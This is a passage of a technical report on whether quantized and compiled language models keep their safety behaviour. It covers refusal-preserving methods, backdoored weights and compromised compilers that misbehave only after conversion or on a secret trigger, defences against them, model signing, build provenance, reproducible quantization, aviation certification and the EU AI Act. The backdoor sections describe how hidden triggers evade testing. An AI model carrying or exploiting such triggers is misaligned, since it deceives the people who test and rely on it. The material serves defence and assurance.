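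Each method was tested at least partly on prompts that weren't used to tune it. Q-realign was calibrated on harmful prompts from one public collection and tested on prompts from another, and critical-weight protection also used separate sets. But both of Q-realign's collections consist mostly of direct harmful requests, so its results may not carry over to jailbreaks. The contrastive loss used no harmful prompts for calibration, but its main test was multiple choice, so it didn't measure refusals.

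Evidence about other languages comes mainly from the Korean and Arabic tests, where the protected builds moved away from the original. Other safeguards, such as activation monitors, need separate tests. Q-realign deliberately moves the activations of harmful prompts, so an existing monitor could give different readings even if refusals improve. The experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights.

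Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who proposed each method. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* independently tested part of Q-resafe, re-implementing its weight selection but not its training. With 20% of Llama's weights protected, Q-resafe's selection gave fewer harmful replies than the paper's own method on one test (3.4% against 4.8%) and more on another (9.3% against 6.7%). The second test has 300 prompts, so the difference there is eight replies, and neither method is clearly better for safety.

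## What if the weights or the tool cannot be trusted?

Rounding errors and ordinary compiler bugs are accidents, so a random sample of prompts can give a reasonable estimate of how often they change a model's decisions. Random sampling stops working when someone deliberately makes the converted model differ from the original, which can happen in at least three ways.

- The tool is honest but the weights aren't. Researchers have built weights that behave normally in tests and misbehave only after quantization or compilation.
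- The weights are trustworthy but the tool isn't. A compromised compiler can insert behaviour that the weights never contained.
- The file's origin is unknown. Someone who downloads a compressed model from a public site may have no way to tell which weights or which tool produced it.

In each of these situations, a test of the original model is no evidence of how the converted file behaves. Weights prepared to become harmful when converted are designed to pass the test. If the compiler is compromised, the harmful behaviour doesn't exist until the model is compiled. If the converted file's origin is unknown, it may not have been made from the tested model.

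Testing the converted file is necessary but may not be enough, because the behaviour may appear only when a prompt contains a phrase the attacker chose, and the test prompts may not include it.

*ImpNet*, by Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, lists three ways an untrusted compiler can reach a user. The user may download a model that someone else compiled, run a compiler that nobody has checked against its source code, or rely on a new optimisation pass that reviewers didn't examine closely. Most detection methods look for tampering in the weights or training data, where tampering by a compiler leaves no trace. Clifford and colleagues urge people with safety-critical models to reject both precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders can't verify. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since some chips depend on their maker's closed software.

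### Can a user disarm suspect weights?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, tested three defences on seven language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They had altered the models so that, after compilation, a trigger phrase in the input produced a chosen wrong answer. The table shows results for models compiled with PyTorch, averaged over four tasks with two answer options each.

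| Defence | Wrong answers on inputs with the trigger | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 98% to 100% |
| Random noise added to the input | 47% | 83% to 100% |
| Higher numerical precision | 77% | 99% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on trusted examples | 0.6% | 100% |

Adding noise requires no training, but its effect was unpredictable. It cut wrong answers from 92% to 25% for one model and from 79% to 78% for another.

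Higher precision uses more memory and computing time, and most of the wrong answers remained. It also reduced the share of trigger inputs that the uncompiled models answered normally, from 89% to 23%. Wang and colleagues count this as a benefit because it makes the tampering easier to detect before deployment. But the models still answered ordinary inputs correctly, so a tester would have to try the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

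Fine-tuning worked best, but it requires trusted examples, computing power and access to the weights. It retrains only the model's later layers. Trusted examples are easy to collect for a two-way decision but much harder for everything a chat model does. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't confirm that fine-tuning has removed the behaviour, and an attacker who expected this defence might prepare weights that resist it. Fine-tuning produces a new model that the developer's earlier safety tests don't cover. It also can't protect against a compromised compiler, because the compiler runs afterwards.

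### Signing a model

A cryptographic signature lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. Signatures rely on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly gives a different string. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes how to sign a model.

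1. The publisher computes a hash for each of the model's files, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. The publisher lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can create it.
3. The user decides whose signatures to accept and checks that one of them is on the manifest.
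4. The user recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, the model fails the check. CoSAI recommends doing this right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

A single manifest for all the files prevents someone from combining genuine weights with a genuine but outdated chat template, for example.

If a private key leaks, a thief could use it to sign malicious models. The signing project Sigstore reduces this risk with short-lived certificates tied to an account. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a software library that can sign models of any format or size with either private keys or Sigstore. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user checking a Sigstore signature specifies the expected signer and the service that verifies the signer's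 identity. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

A signature on the original model doesn't cover a quantized copy, because the weight files have different hashes. CoSAI therefore says that whoever quantizes a model should sign the result. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that an uploader who tampers with the weights during quantization can still produce a valid signature. Even together, the developer's and uploader's signatures don't show that the uploader's file came from the developer's.

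Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model only if the distributor passes on the signed files unchanged, although CoSAI claims that signing eliminates this risk completely. A model-sharing site that converts models to another format also has to be trusted as a producer.

### Recording how somebody made a build

Unlike a signature on the file alone, a signed build record lists the tool, settings and inputs that produced the file. One widely used format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines for software in general. The table shows how a quantizer could fill in the main fields.

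| Field | Possible content for a quantized model |
|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the output file |
| Build type | The procedure, such as quantizing a GGUF file with llama.cpp |
| External parameters | Settings chosen by the user, such as the Q4_K_M format |
| Internal parameters | Settings of the build platform, such as compiler options |
| Resolved dependencies | Hashes of the input weights, calibration data, tool and downloaded scripts |
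| Builder | The platform that did the work, and its version |

A model that passes through an exporter, a quantizer and a compiler needs three records, and each output hash should appear as an input hash in the next record. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly treats services that quantize or prune models as separate parties that must vouch for their own work.

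A build record can comply with SLSA and still be incomplete. SLSA makes internal parameters optional, although someone may need them to repeat the build. It also requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, even at Level 3, currently the highest build level. Liu and Tsai suggest a version for quantization that makes the calibration data and compiler settings mandatory.

Users also have to trust the builder, including the hardware and people behind it. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA gives as an example, attackers compromised the build platform so that it added malicious code to each build. Higher SLSA levels make records harder to forge, but someone who controls the whole platform may still be able to forge one.

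### Repeating the conversion

Users don't have to rely on the record alone if someone else can repeat the conversion and get the same file. Software developers call this a reproducible build. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of packages in one version of the Linux system Debian pass such a check. They tried the same approach on GGUF files from Hugging Face, including a Q4_K_M build of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

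1. They downloaded the uploader's full-precision GGUF file and calibration file. The calibration file estimates how much each weight matters on sample text.
2. They built the version of llama.cpp named on the model's web page and ran its standard Q4_K_M conversion.
3. They compared hashes for each of the 335 tensors. A hash of the whole file could have failed for a trivial reason, because the quantizer also stores the calibration file's location on the user's computer.

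On an Arm computer, only 140 tensors matched, for two reasons. First, the uploader had used a custom mix of number formats, including 32 bits for some tensors, but the web page listed the format only as "Q4_K_M". Second, the Arm compiler used contraction, which computes a × b + c with one rounding step instead of two. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0 if the computer first rounds the product to 1.51, but 0.0029 if it rounds only at the end. When two scales are almost equally good for a group of weights, a rounding difference like this can change which one the quantizer picks.

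| Arm build of llama.cpp | Standard mix of formats | Uploader's mix of formats |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction on (default) | 140 of 335 tensors match | 193 of 335 |
| Contraction off | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |

The researchers could read the uploader's mix of formats from the published file, but had to find the contraction setting by trying both options. On an x86 computer, contraction was already off by default, so the correct mix was enough.

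Liu and Tsai ran the same comparison on eight files from four Qwen models, including this one. With both settings supplied, seven matched on x86 and five on Arm. The one file that matched on neither came from an older llama.cpp release, whose output depends on the instructions available on the processor that built it. The best attempt matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors, and a file of a smaller Qwen model from the same release didn't match either. With the correct mix of formats, two files of an IBM Granite model and all 23 published formats of Qwen3.5-0.8B matched on x86.

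Calibration can also prevent a match. When Liu and Tsai recalculated the calibration file from the same text, its values typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%, and using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors. An uploader therefore has to publish the exact calibration file and its hash. If a tool picks calibration samples at random, it also has to save the samples, or at least the random seed and the data they came from.

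Unpinned versions are another problem, because a script that installs the latest release of a tool may install different code next month. The record therefore has to include the exact version of each component.

Autotuning makes some compiled models hard to reproduce, even on the same computer. NVIDIA's compiler TensorRT times several kernels for each operation and tries to pick the fastest combination. If two kernels take 101 and 102 microseconds, background activity on the computer can change which one measures faster. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* says that repeated builds typically do not give bit-identical results. Developers can save the timings and choices in a cache and set TensorRT to reuse the same kernels. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance* adds that the cached timings are specific to the device, the software versions and certain build settings, so these have to stay the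 same.

Few uploaders publish enough information for anyone to repeat their work. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found none that recorded the full build environment, partly because the GGUF format has no standard field for it. Only 19 named the llama.cpp release. This doesn't mean that the files are impossible to reproduce. The source weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories.

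Turning off contraction would make matches easier with almost no downside. It raised the perplexity of one 4-bit model from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open.

Accepting a near match between weights is risky. Conversions without tampering but with different compiler settings changed about 0.2% of the weights in one model, but Liu and Tsai found that deliberate edits could pass their statistical checks for such differences and still change the model's next token.

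Checking only a random part of the file is also weak against small edits. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker changed 100 of those blocks, a tester needs to recheck about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed block. If the attacker changed only one block, the tester needs to recheck 95% of the file for the same chance.

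When a conversion cannot be repeated exactly, some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This shows that an approved quantizer did the conversion, but not that the quantizer is correct.

### Extensions that run their own code

Many transformation tools and engines accept extensions. If a model uses an operator that the engine doesn't support, the user can install a library that adds it as a custom operator. Compiler plugins can add optimisation passes or kernels, and some models come with scripts that the converter runs to load or rewrite the model.

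An extension usually runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, unless the user isolates it. A malicious custom operator could read users' prompts or change the model's scores. A malicious converter script could alter the weights before the tool hashes them, or steal the key used to sign the result. Graph checks offer little protection, because they may cover only the operator's name and its input and output tensors.

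Extensions can bring in more code while they run. SLSA gives the example of a build script that downloads and runs a second script, which then downloads an archive. Both downloads belong in the build record, but the builder may not detect both.

Some files that look like data can contain code. Loading a model saved in Python's pickle format can run commands hidden in the file, and CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle files as a possible company policy. Chat templates are also small programs, and Liu and Tsai cite two papers from 2026 in which researchers put harmful behaviour into a template without changing any weights.

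Developers can reduce these risks by fixing the exact version and hash of every extension and reviewing its code. They can also run the conversion in an isolated environment with no network access or signing keys, and sign the output on a separate machine. Using only standard operators avoids the need for custom libraries.

### What does a format checker promise?

Passing the ONNX checker does not guarantee that a downloaded file is safe, though users may assume it does. ONNX (2026) explains in its security assurance case what its core software package is meant to protect against.

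The main aim is memory safety, which means a malformed file shouldn't make the program read or write outside the memory reserved for it. Attackers often use such errors to take control of a computer. The aim also covers the checker, the version converter and the code that works out tensor shapes and types. A file can still make these tools use up the computer's memory or processing time, and users have to guard against that themselves.

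Large models often keep their weights in separate files, which the main model file locates by path. ONNX checks these paths so that a malicious model can't use them to read files elsewhere on the computer.

A program has to call ONNX's model checker itself, because loading a model doesn't run it. The checker is best-effort, so a model that passes can still contain nodes that violate the ONNX specification. The ONNX project says its reference implementation, which runs models to show how operators should behave, isn't yet safe for production use on untrusted inputs.

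The assurance case covers the ONNX package, but not other engines, their custom operators or a model's behaviour. A file could follow the specification and still contain the weights of a model that never refuses harmful requests.

### What provenance proves

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and how it was made. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A build record adds the signer's account of how the file was made. If repeating the conversion produces an identical file, that confirms the account for the steps repeated. The table shows which problems a signature and a repeated conversion can detect.

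| Problem | Signature on the converted file | Repeating the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file after signing | Detects it | Detects it |
| The uploader tampers with the weights during quantization and signs the result | Misses it | Detects it |
| A compromised compiler inserts behaviour | Misses it | Detects it only if the repeat uses a clean compiler |
| Someone prepared the original weights to misbehave after conversion | Misses it | Misses it |
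| Honest quantization removes refusals | Misses it | Misses it |

Two people who use the same compromised compiler can get identical files, so at least one of them should build the compiler independently from reviewed source code. Translation validation can also help, because it compares the model's graph before and after compilation without trusting the compiler.

Liu and Tsai mostly began with the uploader's full-precision GGUF file, so a match links the quantized file only to that file, not to the developer's checkpoint. For one model, they also repeated the earlier conversion from the checkpoint, and the result matched exactly. A match doesn't show that the uploader's calibration data was harmless, either. Harmful calibration examples can remove refusals, as they did in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and repeating the quantization exactly with the same data would reproduce the damage.

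None of this proves that a model behaves safely. SLSA's stated scope excludes organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating signed build records as proof of a system's safety. Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost most of its refusals, yet it could have had a valid signature, a complete build record and an exact match.

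However, provenance can link a safety test to the tested file. CoSAI describes signed claims that a model has a property, such as a test score. A developer could sign the refusal results for a converted build together with the build's hash, and a hosting company could then check that it has the same file. The company would still need to use the tested engine and settings, because different ones can change the graph that runs without changing the file's hash.

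## What do aviation certification and AI law require of a converted model?

A company that puts a neural network on an aircraft has to show the regulator that the version on board still behaves like the version it tested, whereas a company that quantizes a chat model can usually decide for itself how carefully to check the result. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) calls this requirement semantics preservation and describes it as the main objective of aviation's upcoming standard for implementing trained models. The EU's AI Act, which also covers chat models, focuses more on who is responsible for a model after someone changes it.

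### From a trained model to code on an aircraft

The European body EUROCAE and the American SAE International are jointly developing the aviation standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. In August 2025, they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but as of autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A supporting document is due in June 2027.

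The most detailed European guidance so far is a concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which published Issue 02 in March 2024. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA applies the paper to individual projects through special conditions, although it isn't law. In June 2026, EASA released a draft Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. EASA is also developing permanent rules. It proposed its first general AI rules in November 2025 but hadn't responded to the public comments by September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

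The table gives the main steps in the European approach and the evidence that each one needs.

| Step | What the company has to show |
|---|---|
| Trained model | It meets its requirements for performance, robustness and generalisation on test data |
| Model description | It defines every operator, and how the operators fit together, without ambiguity |
| Code | Engineers developed it under the usual aviation software standard and can trace it back to the description |
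| Model on the aircraft's processor | It preserves the behaviour and properties of the trained model |

Approval doesn't automatically carry over to new hardware. If a manufacturer moves an approved model to another processor, the concept paper lets it reuse most of its evidence about training data and learning, but all the implementation objectives, IMP-01 to IMP-11, apply again. They all apply, too, when a company buys a ready-made model and has to transform it for its own processor.

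Aviation regulators are starting with machine learning in less critical functions. They grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European regulator, will initially reject machine learning at levels A and B. The FAA, the American regulator, agrees on the evidence for each project separately. One early case is a small level D neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

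### How much may the model change?

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose a way to meet these requirements. They look for an approach between the extremes of repeating every test on the aircraft's processor and reproducing the training software's arithmetic exactly. They begin by distinguishing four levels of detail in a model's description.

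| Level | What the description specifies | A question it settles |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics, with exact numbers | Which numbers does the model add? |
| SL1 | Number formats and out-of-range results | What is 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers, which stop at 127? |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and how to approximate functions such as exp | Is the sum (a + b) + c or a + (b + c)? |
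| SL3 | How the hardware carries out each operation | Does a × b + c round once or twice? |

Exact preservation means both models give identical predictions, which corresponds to SL3. The evidence then has to cover the compiler as well. For instance, a processor may keep extra digits while a number is in a register and lose them when the compiler moves the number to memory. According to Valot and colleagues, an earlier project tried to reproduce a network bit for bit and found it costly.

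Approximate preservation means that the converted model still passes every check against the correct answers that the original passed. Let M be a measure of error, R the largest acceptable value, g a safety budget and ε a limit on how far any prediction may move. The engineers have to choose g and ε so that

if M(original) ≤ R − g and no prediction moves by more than ε, then M(converted) ≤ R.

One test case is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average absolute error is 0.053, and the requirement allows 0.07. If conversion changes no prediction by more than 0.017, the average error can't rise by more than 0.017, so the converted model will still meet the requirement. Engineers calculate this limit, ε, for each measure and use the smallest. For the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues get 0.008 from R², which compares the squared errors with the variation in the correct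 answers.

They then compared the original with converted versions on 4,288 test samples.

| Number format and platform | Largest change in a prediction | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, Intel server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| FP32, generated C code on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| FP16, Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
| BF16, Intel server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers, Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
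| 14-bit integers, Intel server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers, Intel server | 0.02 | No |

The limit of 0.008 is probably too generous. If the original error is e and conversion changes the prediction by d, the squared error becomes e² + 2ed + d². Valot and colleagues bound the middle term using the average of e, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose conversion changes two errors from +1 and −1 to +1.1 and −1.1. The average original error is zero, so the formula gives a maximum rise in mean squared error of 0.01, but the actual rise is 0.21. The formula works when the changes are unrelated to the original errors. A bound that holds in all cases needs the average absolute error. With the published figures, that would lower the limit to about 0.003, which makes the FP16 result borderline, though the FP32 versions would still pass easily.

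A classifier needs a different calculation, because its accuracy doesn't change smoothly with its scores. The engineers apply the earlier margin condition to the whole test set to work out how low accuracy could fall if every score moved by up to ε in the worst direction. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, but the top score leads by less than 2ε on 8 of those, the converted model will label at least 942 correctly.

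Under this approach, the model's designers check the original against the correct answers, allowing for the error budget ε. A supplier can then check that the converted model's predictions stay within ε of the original's, without seeing the correct answers or knowing which measures the designers used.

The weak point is that Valot and colleagues measured the largest change only on test samples. Even if none of 4,288 independent samples exceeds the limit ε, up to about 0.07% of similar inputs could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. They acknowledge the problem and suggest either a proof that covers all inputs or a stated maximum probability of exceeding ε.

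### Why an ONNX file isn't a complete specification

Max pooling, a common operator in image models, shows why the description has to be precise. It replaces each small window of an image with its largest value. When the windows don't fit the image exactly, the software pads the edges. Gauffriau and colleagues point out that training frameworks do this differently. Keras's "same" setting pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally.

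Keras and PyTorch can give different results when max pooling the same image. For a 3 × 3 image numbered 1 to 9 row by row, with 2 × 2 windows that move two steps at a time, Keras with "same" padding returns 5, 6, 8 and 9, while PyTorch with a padding of 1 returns 1, 3, 7 and 9. Both results are 2 × 2, so a shape check would not catch the mistake if a converter treated the two settings as equivalent. The safe conversion adds the padding as a separate step before the pooling.

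Gauffriau and colleagues chose the NNEF format, partly because it lists the padding on each side. Valot and colleagues chose ONNX because more tools support it, but they found two gaps in its standard. Some operator definitions leave out critical details, so ONNX only roughly meets SL0. The standard also records each tensor's number format without defining what happens when a result doesn't fit, so two programs could both follow it and still handle an overflow differently. ONNX therefore falls short of SL1.

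The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group is writing a safety profile, a stricter set of rules for using ONNX, to close such gaps. Jenn says in *SONNX* that the profile should meet industrial safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. The group's members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the software company Critical Software, which describes the work in *Dependable AI*.

A related code repository, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies the method to a small set of operators. Each operator has an informal document for human readers and a formal specification for Why3, a program for checking proofs about software. A simplified example for addition follows.

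1. The informal document explains the operator in words, with a formula and an example. For lists A and B, the formula is C[i] = A[i] + B[i], so (1, 2, 3) + (10, 20, 30) = (11, 22, 33). The document also states restrictions. ONNX lets a program add tensors of different shapes by repeating the smaller one, for example, and a safety profile has to say whether that is allowed.
2. The abstract specification expresses the same thing in logic. If A and B have the same shape, then C has that shape too, and each of its entries is the sum of the two entries in the same position.
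3. The concrete version is a loop over computer memory. In a table with three columns, the entry in row r and column c sits at position 3r + c, counting from 0.
4. Why3 and its solvers prove that the loop meets the abstract specification. The key claim is that after k steps the first k entries are correct. This is true at the start, when k is 0, and each step adds one more correct entry. The proof also has to show that the loop never reads or writes outside the tensors' memory.
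5. Why3 generates C code from the concrete version.

The same method applies to operators that are much easier to get wrong than addition. It also gives engineers a trusted reference for testing faster implementations. The equivalence checkers described earlier could use such definitions too.

The proof does not cover the program that runs. The repository compiles the generated C only to check its syntax, so a fault in the code generation or in the C compiler could remain. Slides from HASLab, a Portuguese software laboratory, describe a further step that uses a tool called Frama-C to prove properties of the C code itself. That work covers two operators, "where" and "clip", and checks that they fit together by showing that the output guarantees of the first match the input requirements of the second.

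### Checking a tool's output or qualifying the tool

Generated code has to meet aviation requirements besides giving the right numbers. A person should be able to trace each part of the code back to the model, and engineers have to know the longest time it can take to run. Gauffriau and colleagues conclude that the memory, the assignment of work to processors and the order of operations should be fixed in advance. Ordinary engines make many of these choices while the model runs.

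ACETONE, an open-source code generator, turns a network into C code of this kind. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, 2023) reports that ONERA can automatically generate C code that is functionally equivalent to a feed-forward network and has predictable timing. Valot and colleagues ran ACETONE on a small network that estimates aircraft loads. On an embedded processor, the generated code's predictions differed from the original network's by at most 0.0000007, the same maximum difference as with another generator, onnx2c.

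The engineers had to rebuild their other network by hand in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, because neither generator supported its LSTM operators, which process a sequence of measurements. They also had to adjust the exported ONNX files to suit the generators. Somebody has to check each of these additional transformations.

Ordinary software tests give little help here. Engineers usually measure how much of the code their tests have run, but Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single input can exercise an entire neural network. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence that the weights and axes are correct.

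Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a company can use an unqualified tool if it verifies the tool's output. It has to qualify the tool if it uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required check and doesn't verify the output in some other way. The companion standard DO-330 describes how to qualify a tool at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
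|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company also uses its results to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An ONNX-to-C generator belongs in the top row, so a level C project would need to qualify it at TQL-3 or check the code it produces. A script that compares the original and converted predictions can't put an error into the aircraft but could miss one, so it would usually need TQL-5.

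Companies test the compiled program on the target processor and rarely qualify the C compiler itself. Checking the output is also more realistic for most machine-learning tools, because a qualification applies to a particular version of a tool used in a particular way, and tools such as PyTorch's compiler and llama.cpp change often.

### When does changing a model make someone responsible?

Under the EU AI Act, most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or border control, Article 25 can transfer this role to another company. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

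Under the EU AI Act, a change to a system is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention quantization or conversion, so whether either counts as a substantial modification depends on the case.

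- If the provider assessed a 4-bit build from the start, releasing that build is a planned change and doesn't count.
- If a customer quantizes the system without any such plan, and the result no longer meets the Act's accuracy or robustness requirements, the change very probably counts. The customer then becomes the provider and needs a new assessment.
- If a customer only exports the model to another format and can show that its behaviour stays the same, the change probably doesn't count.

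These duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products such as medical devices. Systems already in service on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether moving an old system to a new chip with a quantized model would be a significant design change.

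The EU AI Act mostly does not apply directly to civil aviation, because it leaves equivalent requirements to aviation law. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal partly to provide them.

The rules are different for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Duties for their providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, first published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model counts as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the most capable ones) and a third of 10²³ for the rest. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

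Ordinary quantization takes far less than a third of the computation used to train the model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 7 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. A quantizer that calibrates on 128 samples of 2,048 tokens needs about 10¹⁶ operations, even at six per weight for each token. That is about 20 million times less than a third of the training computation. Exporting, pruning and merging usually take little computation too.

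Computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Some of the quantized builds described earlier lost most of their refusals, but producing them would not have made anyone a new provider under this test. A company that uses such a build in a high-risk system could still become responsible under Article 25, where responsibility depends on the effect on compliance rather than the amount of computation.

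### From small networks to language models

Error budgets carry over well to language models. Suppose a developer requires a chat model to refuse at least 95% of a set of harmful requests. In the earlier release test, the original model refused 96.0% and the converted one 94.2%. The original exceeded the requirement by one percentage point, which is the error budget for conversion. Conversion lowered the refusal rate by 1.8 points, so the build fails. Setting the requirement first gives developers a reason for the non-inferiority margin, which they otherwise tend to pick by convention.

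The rule about new hardware would also be useful. Under it, a host that changes its chip, engine or number format could keep the evidence about training but would have to repeat the tests of the running model. A language model uses many of the same basic operators as a small network, so verified definitions of addition or matrix multiplication would help with both.

The limit on how much any output may change is harder to apply to a language model. The weight estimator returns one number, and a change of 0.003 is small whatever the input. In a language model, an equally small change in a score can alter the whole reply, so limiting score changes doesn't limit how much the replies can differ.

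Full SL3 specifications are also harder to write for a busy chat service than for an aircraft network. An aircraft network can run the same operations in the same order every time, but in a serving engine the order can depend on the batch size unless the kernels are written to keep it fixed.

Aviation engineers also know more about what their model will receive than developers of a chat model, whose users can type anything. Aviation engineers define the model's operating conditions in advance, such as ranges of speed and altitude, and choose test data to cover them.

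EASA's concept paper also requires companies to analyse any functions they don't need in a ready-made model, and to prepare to deactivate them. For a language model that only has to summarise maintenance reports, these would include writing poems, giving medical advice and explaining how to make weapons. Nobody has a reliable way to switch these functions off, because jailbreaks can get around refusals and quantization can partly undo unlearning.
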